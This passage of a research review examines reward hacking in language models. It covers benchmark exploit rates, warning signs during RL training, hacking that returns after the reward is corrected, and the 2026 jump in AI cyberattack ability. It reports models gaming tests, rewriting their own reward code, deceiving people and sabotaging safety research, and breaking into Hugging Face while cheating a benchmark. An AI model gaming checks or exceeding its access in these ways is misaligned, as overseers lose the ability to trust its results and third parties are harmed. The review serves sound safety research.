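The same model can look restrained on one benchmark and reckless on another. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, asked seven agents to build predictive models from tables of data and maximise a public test score. Flaws planted in the data let an agent inflate that score in ways that failed on hidden data. Rates averaged 20.8% to 76.1%, according to two language models acting as judges. Four of the seven agents used models that had also played the text games:

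| Model | Text games (Roth and colleagues) | Data tasks (Prasad and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.0% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.2% | 62.2% |

Sonnet 4.6 cheated half as often as Kimi K2.5 in the games and more than three times as often on the data tasks.

Newer models show the same inconsistency. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) added reference solutions and hidden tests to 89 command-line tasks, in a folder with a note explaining what they were for. Given no warning, Kimi K3 opened them in 22.7% of tasks, Claude Opus 5 in 30.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 34.5%, GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. They also tested all the models except Gemini on two older benchmarks. The four models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions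 and can be passed only by cheating, but on at most 2% in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most on the command-line tasks and least on ImpossibleBench.

The benchmarks disagree less than these numbers make it seem, because they measure different things. A model can pass ImpossibleBench only by cheating, while it can pass the command-line tasks honestly. The benchmarks also define a hack differently, and in the command-line tasks, just opening one of the planted files counts. One such run was counted as a hack even though Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it, which is very different from secretly faking a result.

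Exploit rates also depend on the instructions and the environment. A general warning not to exploit loopholes cut the rate by roughly half for four of the five newer models, but Gemini's rose to 59.8%. Thaman reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% by restricting file access and checking results more strictly, with almost no loss of successful work.

### Changing the training and keeping the size

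DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same 671-billion-parameter base model. DeepSeek post-trained V3 mainly on examples to imitate, and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Thaman measured exploit rates of 0.6% for V3 (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and 13.9% for R1-Zero (10.0% to 18.5%). Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large, and model size can't explain it either. But the two models' entire post-training differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

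Thaman also reports that R1-Zero cheated more than V3 in each of the four task families, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. In one family, a single exploit would be more than 1% of the results at the sample size given, so V3's reported rates, which are between 0.4% and 0.8% in all four families, can't be simple counts.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison by training the same two models with different kinds of reinforcement learning. One model cheated on 52% of problems in a version of ImpossibleBench after training that rewarded hacks, and on 0.5% after ordinary coding training. For the other model, the rates were 13% and 6.4%. Changing what was rewarded changed the cheating rate about a hundredfold for the first model and twofold for the second.

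Reward hacking rates can also fall as models get stronger. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's published safety tests, gives a rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems for Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 45.0% for the less capable Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt discouraged cheating, the rates were 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. The two models differ in both capability and training, so the figures don't show which one lowered the rate.

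### What a low rate predicts

Whether a low rate comes from inability or restraint matters for the model's successor. In this invented example, two models both cheat on 2% of tasks:

| | Able to use the exploit (c) | Uses it when able (u) | Measured rate | If the next model is able to on 90% of tasks | If the next model uses it half the time it can |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly unable | 2% | 100% | 2% | 90% | 1% |
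| Mostly restrained | 80% | 2.5% | 2% | 2% | 40% |

The danger for the first model is a gain in capability, and for the second it is a change in post-training, which can happen without such a gain.

Kimi K2.5's rate on the data tasks was low partly because it often didn't do the work, recording no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. In the runs with recorded experiments, Prasad and colleagues found a rate of 46.8%, close to GPT-5.4's 50.0%. A successor that did the work more reliably could therefore double the overall rate without being any more likely to cheat when it does the work.

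In a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, models trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks rewrote the code that set their own reward in under 1% of attempts. The models were probably able to do this but rarely did it spontaneously, which is how *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) interprets the low rate. Further training against gaming did not eliminate the behaviour.

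A model may also hold back from exploits because it recognises a test, in which case its exploit rate in ordinary use could be much higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, and says readers should weigh that absence alongside evidence that the model knew it was being evaluated.

For a known loophole, developers can estimate c with the practice-environment test described earlier. If the model mostly fails, methods for forecasting abilities may give some notice of when a later model will succeed. If it mostly succeeds, those methods help little, because the next model's exploit rate will depend largely on post-training that hasn't happened yet.

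## Does anything measurable change before reward hacking takes hold in training?

During reinforcement learning, a model's hack rate can stay low for a hundred updates and then climb steeply. In 2026, several teams tested language models repeatedly during training to see whether anything else changes first. Such a change, called a precursor, could give developers time to pause a run or fix the reward before an exploit spreads.

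### Three abilities that come first

Beigi, Jin and Huang made the most detailed attempt to answer this question in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained models on programming-contest problems and rewarded them for the share of tests passed in an incomplete set with three known loopholes. A complete set of tests gave the true score, which was not used in training. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones.

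The researchers suspected that a model learns about its evaluator before exploiting it, and they split this knowledge into three abilities: judging whether a program really solves the problem, predicting whether limited tests would accept it, and explaining how a wrong program could pass. At each stage of training, they showed the model the same set of programs, without test results, and asked one question about each ability. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. Human checkers agreed with them on whether a grade should be high or low in 92% of audited examples.

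In the main run, which used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model, the changes came in this order:

| Training step | What changed |
|---|---|
| 27 | The model judges correctness |
| 47 | It predicts what the tests accept |
| About 100 | The true score peaks at 0.49 |
| 103 | The model explains how a wrong program can pass |
| 164 | Sustained hacking begins (at least 25% of attempts at two checks in a row) |

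The hack rate eventually approached 65%. By then the true score had fallen to 0.12, while the score on the incomplete tests had reached 0.86.

The first two abilities are weak evidence of danger, because an honest programmer needs them too. The third is more specific to cheating, and both its appearance and the peak in the true score came about 60 steps before sustained hacking. If the score fell fast enough at first, a developer able to run complete tests on a sample of attempts might have noticed a problem without asking the model anything.

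The model's reasoning about hacks changed as well. When Beigi and colleagues showed it a fixed set of hacks at step 40, its answers justified 82% of them as correct solutions and described 11% as wrong. By step 200, those figures were 14% and 74%. This fits EleutherAI's finding that early exploits mostly look accidental, and the gradualist view that mild, unintentional failures come before deliberate ones. But an accidental hack is hard to catch by reading the model's reasoning, since the reasoning contains no plan to cheat. Even when the model could explain an exploit when asked directly, its written reasoning during training omitted the explanation in about a third of cases.

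### Forecasting hacking from a combined score

The researchers combined the three abilities into one number. For each of n known hacks, let C, P and E be the model's grades for judging correctness, predicting the tests and explaining the gap. The combined score is the share of hacks on which all three grades are at least 4:

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[C_i \ge 4,\; P_i \ge 4,\; E_i \ge 4\right]$$

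The score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. Higher scores meant sustained hacking was closer. It was more than 60 steps away at a score of 0.15 and about 20 steps away at 0.55.

To check whether the score added anything to the current hack rate, Beigi and colleagues sorted 200 checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from before sustained hacking by both measures. The table gives the hack rate 20 steps later:

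| Hack rate now | Low combined score | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| Intermediate | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

One model hardly ever hacked but had a high combined score. It went on to hack more than a model that already hacked in 15% to 30% of attempts but had a low score. Predicting from the early hack rate alone would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

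This is good evidence that the score provides extra information, though the number of training steps might provide much of the same. Of two checkpoints with hack rates below 5%, the one with the higher score probably comes from later in training, when hacking is closer anyway. Neighbouring checkpoints are also very similar, so 200 of them provide far fewer than 200 independent observations. A harder test would compare many runs at the same step and check whether the score predicts which will hack first.

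The timing of hacking varies enough to make that test worthwhile. When Deng and colleagues used five real runs of a training recipe to predict when hacking would typically take hold in five more runs of the same recipe, the average error was 23.5%. Their simulator's error was about half that. A 40-step lead in one set-up may therefore be much longer or shorter in another. Forty steps may also pass quickly, so a developer would need automatic checks that can pause the run.

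### Most probes need known exploits

The main limit of the combined score is that someone has to supply the hacks. Beigi and colleagues asked about programs that used loopholes they had planted. If a model were discovering a different loophole, its score on these examples might not change, or it might rise because the model was learning about evaluators in general.

The researchers found some evidence of generality in the model's internal activity. For each ability, they calculated a direction by taking the average activity when the model's answers earned high grades and subtracting the average when the grades were low. Activity further along this direction should mean more of the ability. The directions worked fairly well on types of exploit left out of the calculation, with AUROC scores of 81% to 86%, where guessing scores 50%. But all the exploits were ways of fooling the same kind of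 test harness, so the result is only weak evidence about a very different loophole.

The internal measures crossed their thresholds at steps 22, 43 and 96, slightly before the answers to direct questions did. However, the researchers calculated the directions from the model at step 200, after it had learned to hack, so a developer watching a first run would not have them yet. The progress measures for grokking have the same problem. The directions seem to matter for hacking, since removing all three lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points and barely affected ordinary coding accuracy, though many of the former hacks became failures instead of correct solutions.

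EleutherAI tried to estimate how often a model would produce an exploit while exploits were still too rare to measure. It started the model's reasoning with text that tends to lead to exploits, counted how often exploits followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text unaided. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was 3 in a billion, but the true rate was about 3 in 10,000.

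The trend in the estimates was much more useful than their level. The trend over the first few checkpoints separated, without error, the six cases where an exploit later became common from the ten where it did not. But eight of those ten came from models not trained on exploits, which makes the task far easier than monitoring a real run. The experiment also used fine-tuning on examples instead of reinforcement learning.

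Wu and Tang built a measure of reward hacking that doesn't require knowing the exploit in advance. They wrote pairs of sentences about non-coding tasks, contrasting a shortcut with proper work, such as closing a support ticket without fixing the problem versus fixing it. The difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of sentence gave them a "shortcut" direction. This direction distinguished hacks from other attempts with an AUROC of 97%, while directions for unrelated traits such as wordiness scored between 51% and 57%. The shortcut measure rose together with the hack rate, so it seems to detect hacking under way more than warn of it beforehand. It could still help detect an exploit that nobody had anticipated, although Wu and Tang tested it on only one kind of exploit.

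Another candidate, the variance of the hidden reward within a batch, gives no advance warning. Prime Intellect found that this variance peaked within two steps of the hack taking off. It must peak around then, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half, meaning that half the responses already contain the hack.

Prime Intellect's word experiments suggest that a better way to notice an unknown reward is to look for other changes in the model's output. Training a model to use "Tuesday" in forest stories also raised the share of stories containing "iron" by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, because the model started writing a different kind of story. Training it to use "copper" caused almost no such changes, however, so this check could miss an exploit that fits naturally into ordinary work.

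### What a corrected reward leaves behind

The gradualist reply assumes that developers can correct a failure once they see it. Beigi and colleagues tested this assumption by copying the 14-billion-parameter model at step 180, when it hacked in about 40% of attempts, and continuing its training with different rewards.

Under the correct reward, the hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, and honest solutions recovered. But the combined score stayed at about 0.73. The model had mostly stopped using the exploits, though it could still explain them as well as before. When the researchers restored the flawed reward after 80 steps of training with the correct one, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

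Some of that speed comes from starting at a hack rate of 3%. If the odds of hacking grow by a constant factor per step, as in the logistic growth described earlier, a model that goes from 3% to 25% in 22 steps would need about 54 steps if it started at 0.1%, which is still much less than 164. Unless hacking was far rarer than 0.1% at the start of the original run, the model had probably kept something it learned the first time.

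When the researchers closed any two of the three loopholes, the model shifted to the third and was exploiting it in 49% to 61% of attempts 60 steps later. The model got better at explaining the remaining loophole 12 to 17 steps before it used that loophole more. This warning was shorter than in the original run, probably because the model already knew how to hack.

Correcting the reward therefore works in the narrow sense that gradualists need, as long as the whole reward is correct and stays correct. This is much less reassuring for a developer who patches the exploits found so far and then uses the same model in a new environment with a different flaw. A low hack rate after the patch would be little help in predicting how fast hacking could return.

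The score's persistence also limits its use as an alarm. Under correct reward, the model scored about 0.73 but hacked in only 3% of attempts, so a high score doesn't mean that hacking will follow. The score measures something close to the model's ability to hack, while the reward largely determines how often it does. Only random reward erased the signal, lowering the score from 0.74 towards its honest baseline of about 0.15 over 70 steps.

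A badly chosen correction can speed up an exploit. Prime Intellect told a 1-billion-parameter model not to write about metals while secretly rewarding it for the word "silver". Use of the word began rising sharply at step 41, compared with step 64 without the instruction. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the rise began at step 53 instead of 66. The company suggests that mentioning metals made the word more likely, even though the instruction was to avoid them.

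### Conditions to check before or early in training

Some warning signs concern the training conditions more than the model. In Wu and Tang's experiment, where tampering faded and then returned, the sign was that honest solutions earned too little reward. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test, but nothing extra for passing most of them. The two small models rarely earned the 3 honestly on medium and hard problems, so once they found a way to tamper that worked, they had little reward from honest solutions to favor those instead.

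Tampering returned sooner when honest reward was scarcer. By the end of ordinary training, Phi-4-mini hacked in 99.9% of attempts and Llama-3.2-3B in 78.9%. Their ability to solve problems honestly had also suffered. Without access to the tests, Phi-4-mini then solved 1.2% of the test problems, compared with 15.2% after training that never allowed tampering.

The first attempts at tampering were visible from the start and were clumsy, as gradualists would predict. A developer who read them would have had about 25 training updates of warning. When the model returned to honest work, its low success rate was also easy to measure and was another sign that hacking might take hold.

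Deng and colleagues found that the order of the problems also matters, possibly for the same reason. When training started with easy problems and moved to hard ones later, hacking took over sooner than with many other orders. They suggest that correct solutions become scarce towards the end, so hacks face less competition. They used their simulator to choose four better orders, which in real runs nearly doubled the average time before hacking took over and slightly improved honest performance. The simulator needs examples of the exploit from earlier runs, so it can't choose an order that protects against an unknown exploit.

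Inspecting the examples used to prepare a model can also reveal a risk of reward hacking before tests of the model do. In *Countdown-Code*, OpenAI's o4-mini produced worked solutions to arithmetic puzzles for other models to learn from, and it sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. The filter kept every solution that passed the tests, including the cheats, which made up about 1.2% of the final examples. Models trained on these examples still almost never hacked when reinforcement learning began, but some learned to exploit the tests within 100 steps.

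The team then varied the share of cheating examples while keeping the total at 2,000. Three small models began hacking earliest at a share of 10% or 20%, and later at 5%. A developer could therefore reduce the risk by removing cheating examples, even if some slipped through.

### Three model sizes

Precursors within a run don't show whether a smaller model would have warned about a larger one. Beigi and colleagues repeated their experiment with other Qwen2.5 models and described the results as showing a threshold:

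| Parameters | Final combined score | Final hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.10 | 8% |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 48% |
| 14 billion | 0.78 | 65% |

Three model sizes are too few to establish a threshold, and the results fit a steady rise with each doubling of size at least as well. From 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, size doubles about 2.2 times and the hack rate rises by 40 percentage points, or about 18 per doubling. From 7 to 14 billion, size doubles once and the rate rises by 17 points. Testing a model with 3 billion parameters would help to settle the question. Its hack rate should be about 26% if the rise is steady, but would probably be near 8% or 48% if there is a sharp threshold between 1.5 and 7 billion.

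The results for different sizes may not be directly comparable either. The 7-billion-parameter figures appear to come from a base model, while the 14-billion-parameter model had been instruction-tuned, or trained to follow requests. In the same study, instruction tuning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's combined score from 0.62 to 0.74, most of the way to the larger model's 0.78. All the models also had the same training budget, so a small model that learned more slowly could have looked safe because training stopped too soon.

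Even the smallest model's hack rate of 8% provided some warning. A developer who checked 100 independent attempts would almost certainly find at least one hack, which would reveal the flaw in the reward. Predicting a 65% hack rate from that would be much harder.

Model size was also a poor guide to reward hacking in *Countdown-Code*. Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to hack. One was the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model mentioned earlier, which changed the puzzle to fit an answer it could compute. The 7-billion-parameter version learned to hack only after training on the contaminated examples, and it disabled the check instead, so a developer who had studied only the smaller model would have guarded against the wrong exploit.

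### From mild gaming to wider misbehaviour

The gradualist argument also depends on mild failures revealing something about serious ones. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that could be gamed in increasingly sophisticated ways. The models then rewrote the code that set their own reward in under 1% of attempts, without having been trained to do so. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, neither retraining the models to avoid gaming nor training them to be harmless eliminated this behavior.

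This supports the gradualist claim that mild gaming can come first and warn of something worse. It gives less support to the claim that correcting the mild form is enough. The researchers chose the order of the tasks, so the study can't show that ordinary training would move from mild gaming to serious tampering in the same way. According to the review, whether such tampering would arise under natural conditions is an open question.

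MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a wider effect at Anthropic, using coding environments from the company's production training. As Rogero describes it, models that learned to hack became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Later training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only conversations would have believed the correction had worked.

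In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the central result with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, hinted at ways of cheating, and checked it throughout training for harmful behaviour unrelated to coding. This behaviour increased at about the same time as hacking, and did not increase in runs that never learned to hack. A developer who waited for hacking to become common before intervening might therefore already have a model that misbehaved more widely.

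Beigi and colleagues report a longer warning. Their combined score rose about 45 training steps before misaligned answers to questions outside coding became more common, and it accounted for 77% of the variation in those answers between checkpoints. Both increase during training, so a strong correlation is unsurprising, and the 45-step lead is the more interesting result.

The wider effect doesn't always appear. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reproduced some of it at the UK AI Security Institute. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports models that learned to hack without becoming severely misaligned. The post notes that MacDiarmid and colleagues also trained their models on synthetic documents, which may have contributed to the stronger effect. A model that reward hacks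 is therefore worth testing for wider misbehaviour, though it may not show any.

MacDiarmid and colleagues could largely prevent the wider effect by telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny confirmed this, although they note that Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit. Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the same attitude in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this attitude when questioned and defended it in debate. After it learned to hack, however, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents (scoring 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36), the opposite of what a developer would have expected from its answers before reinforcement learning.

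## Did the 2026 advance in AI hacking ability come with warning?

Most experiments on reward hacking use small models or planted loopholes. Computer security offers evidence from the strongest models, because several organisations were already measuring how well those models could attack software when that ability rose sharply in April 2026. In this field, "exploit" means a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, which is a narrower meaning than a strategy for hacking a reward.

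### Finding a flaw and using it

An attacker has to find a software flaw, then write an exploit that uses it to do something forbidden, such as reading a private file. The research group Epoch AI stresses in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that these are separate skills, so someone who can find a flaw may not be able to exploit it.

In March 2026, the best models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in the Firefox web browser in two weeks. The company then asked the model to write exploits for the flaws it had reported. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in two of about 350 attempts, and only in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's normal protections.

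Five other Claude models never succeeded. If each of them had 350 attempts, its true success rate could have been as high as 0.9%, which is above the 0.6% that Opus 4.6 achieved. Even 350 attempts per model are too few to clearly distinguish two models that both succeed so rarely.

### From two software exploits to 181

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview a month later, on 7 April. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Firefox test with the new model, which produced 181 working exploits and partly succeeded in 29 more attempts.

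They also ran models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash at each, from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the lowest two tiers, one at tier 3 and none above that. Mythos Preview caused roughly twice as many in the lowest two tiers (595), a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5.

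The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar contrast in simulated attacks on whole networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours in total. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

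The share of attempts that completed the attack rose from 0% to 30%, while the average number of steps rose by 38%. The step count is better evidence of improvement, because a difference between zero and three successes in ten attempts could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to do any of this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the new abilities to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. AISI takes a similar view of hacking ability across recent models, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will become able to attack software only if they train it to.

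### Combining fifteen benchmarks

Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test the ability to build software exploits, into one index. The models had not all been tested on the same benchmarks, so a plain average would not work. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* compares the method it used instead to chess ratings, which can put players and puzzles on the same scale.

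Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for its general index, which the security index modifies. If model m has capability C and benchmark b has difficulty D, the expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how quickly scores change around that point. With a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80%, and with a slope of 0.08 it needs about 35. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the known scores.

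To judge whether a model is ahead of schedule, Epoch AI draws a straight line through the index scores since early 2025. If the line rises by b points a month and a new model scores g points above it, then

$$\text{months ahead} = \frac{g}{b}$$

Before Mythos Preview, the trend on Anthropic's index of general ability rose by 13.6 points a year, or 1.13 a month, according to figures quoted in a discussion of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which puts it about five months ahead.

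On Epoch AI's security index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Mythos Preview's interval includes five months, so these figures don't show that its hacking ability had advanced more than its general ability.

### The same advance on two graphs

Counting working software exploits is an all-or-nothing metric. An illustration shows how much of the rise from 2 to 181 the scoring could explain. Suppose that the index rises by one point a month, that Opus 4.6 was on the trend line in February, and that Mythos Preview was seven points above the line in April, and so nine points above Opus 4.6. Suppose also that both models had 350 attempts at the Firefox test. Fitting the index formula to their two results gives these counts for models exactly on the old trend:

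| Month in 2026 | Index points above Opus 4.6 | Working software exploits in 350 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| February | 0 | 2 |
| April | 2 | 6 |
| June | 4 | 19 |
| August | 6 | 55 |
| October | 8 | 131 |
| November | 9 | 181 |

On these assumptions, nine months of ordinary progress would also have multiplied the count by ninety. The increase was unusual because it took only two months. On the index, the leap appears as a steeper stretch of a curve that was already rising.

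Epoch AI published this curve in June, so nobody had it in April. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym and ExploitBench, two benchmarks that came out after the first comparisons with GPT-5.5. Many of the older tests were too easy to separate the two models. As with GPT-3's arithmetic, the smoother measure came too late to serve as a warning.

### A visible trend with an unexpected date

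People who followed the field knew that hacking ability was rising fast. The firm Lyptus Research had measured how long experts would need for the security tasks that models could complete. The Decoder reports that this length had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Clark (2026) summarised the study in *Import AI 452* on 6 April, the day before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The best models he listed succeeded half the time on tasks that took experts 3.2 hours.

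Anthropic had also given a specific warning. Its March post on Firefox said that the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them was unlikely to last very long, and Ben Asher and colleagues called the two successes "an important early warning sign". They were right about the direction, but neither post said when the gap would close. Opus 4.6 was the only model with a success rate above zero, so the results couldn't show how fast the rate was rising.

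Extrapolating from existing trends would not have given the date of the advance either. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated how quickly the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was doubling. The estimated doubling time was eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, the first estimate implies tasks 2.8 times as long and the second 5.9 times as long, so forecasts were already uncertain.

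Even at the faster rate, two months of progress should have made the tasks that models could complete only about a third longer. Mythos Preview instead completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, each at least eight hours long, on every attempt, so the tests could no longer measure its limit. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecaster wrote that they had "completely failed to anticipate" the jump in general ability.

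Another increase came between two versions of the same model, Mythos Preview. The first version AISI tested never finished a simulation called Cooling Tower. A newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and finished another simulation, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10. Epoch AI notes that an early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, which helps explain why some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated. A developer who tests one saved copy of a model and releases a later one could miss a change of this size.

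### More flaws found, but also more searching

The advance had large practical effects, though they are a poor measure of how much models had improved at finding flaws. Before Mythos Preview, monthly disclosures of serious flaws across 21 major software organisations had never exceeded about 490. Epoch AI counted around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July.

But people were also searching much harder for flaws. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected organisations to secure their software, along with up to $100 million in credits to pay for its use. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if as much had been spent on running them. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

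The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, had used other AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

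Firefox's record suggests that better models and more effort both mattered. Rob Wiblin reports in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that Firefox made 25 security fixes in January, about 65 a month in February and March, when Anthropic was using Opus 4.6, and 423 in April. He credits both Mythos Preview and the software that ran the search. He also argues that "straight lines on graphs don't preclude huge jumps in practical impact". That seems right, since a small gain in reliability can make a search worth running on thousands of programs at once. Software maintainers would not have known from a forecast of index scores alone to expect several times as many reports.

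### What later models did to the trend

In May, AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break from the earlier trend or the start of a faster one. Later results make an isolated break look unlikely. By July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) placed GPT-5.6 Sol far above the earlier trend too. Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, returned to the company's old trend in general ability, but it was less capable than Mythos Preview, so it is weak evidence of how fast the best models were improving.

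The next OpenAI model brought another large gain. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol on several sets of security tasks, and AISI tested both on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real systems (226 challenges) | 15% | 38% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
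| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% of completed runs |

The odds of success rose about 3.5 times in the first row and 3.9 times in the second. These gains are large, but they look much less abrupt than the one in the last row, which covers a single network. Hacking involves several skills, and a jump in one doesn't imply a jump in all of them. The ability to avoid detection hardly changed, and neither model solved any of Irregular's hardest challenges on real systems.

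AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the Zero Energy network had stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the simulation had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. OpenAI's usual safeguards were also switched off.

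AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", as Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The surprise came eight months after Mythos Preview. AISI had been tracking the trend closely and knew that progress was fast, but it could not predict from this how long a particular test would remain difficult.

### Hacking on request

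Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to find flaws and write software exploits, and AISI gave it a network and told it to break in. The tests therefore gave little information about whether models would attack software without being told to. The testers also knew what success looked like, whereas reward hacking is unrequested and may use an exploit that developers haven't thought of.

The two kinds of hacking can overlap. While testing Opus 4.6 on Firefox, Ben Asher and colleagues had to strengthen their automatic checker several times because the model kept finding ways to pass without writing a real software exploit. In July, OpenAI reported that two of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security benchmark. Epoch AI thinks the models' ability to do this was foreseeable, but the details of the incident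 were not.

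## What does each side imply for catching new exploits early?

Epoch AI judged that the ability behind the Hugging Face break-in was foreseeable but the details were not. More generally, a developer can forecast a model's overall ability well and still not know which exploit it will find next. The two sides disagree about how much the general trend helps developers catch a particular exploit.

### The argument that there will be no warning

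The pessimistic argument has three premises:

- Some harmful exploits are out of reach for weak systems.
- Some of these come within reach between one tested system and the next.
- Nothing that developers measured beforehand reveals this.

If all three are true of an exploit, the first sign of it is the exploit in use.

There is good evidence that some exploits need a capable system. To carry out one such exploit, Opus 4.6 had to recognise a benchmark, find its answer key and decode it, and it usually failed.

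Whether an exploit arrives between two tests depends on how often developers test and how steeply the ability rises. Suppose a developer can detect an exploit once it works in 1% of attempts, and wants to find it before it works in half of them. Going from 1% to 50% multiplies the odds of success by 99. If the odds grow tenfold every three months, this takes about six months. A developer who tests a new model every two months gets about three chances to notice the exploit, while one who tests every eight months has a one in four chance of missing the whole rise. A model that is far ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview was in hacking, has the same effect as a long gap between tests.

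Companies sometimes apply one assessment to several models, which lengthens the gap between assessments. For example, Anthropic argued that its conclusion about sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also covered future models within a specified scope, according to a review by METR (2025), an AI evaluation nonprofit. This is reasonable if behaviour changes slowly within that scope, but a sharp change would go untested.

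Tests can also become too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, although the results looked roughly on trend. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A developer can therefore know that a model is on trend without knowing what it cannot do.

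The third premise is the most doubtful. In most of the sudden changes described so far, something else changed first, but researchers often worked out what to measure only afterwards. It is therefore much easier to defend the claim that no one measured a warning sign than the claim that there was none to measure.

### The gradualist case

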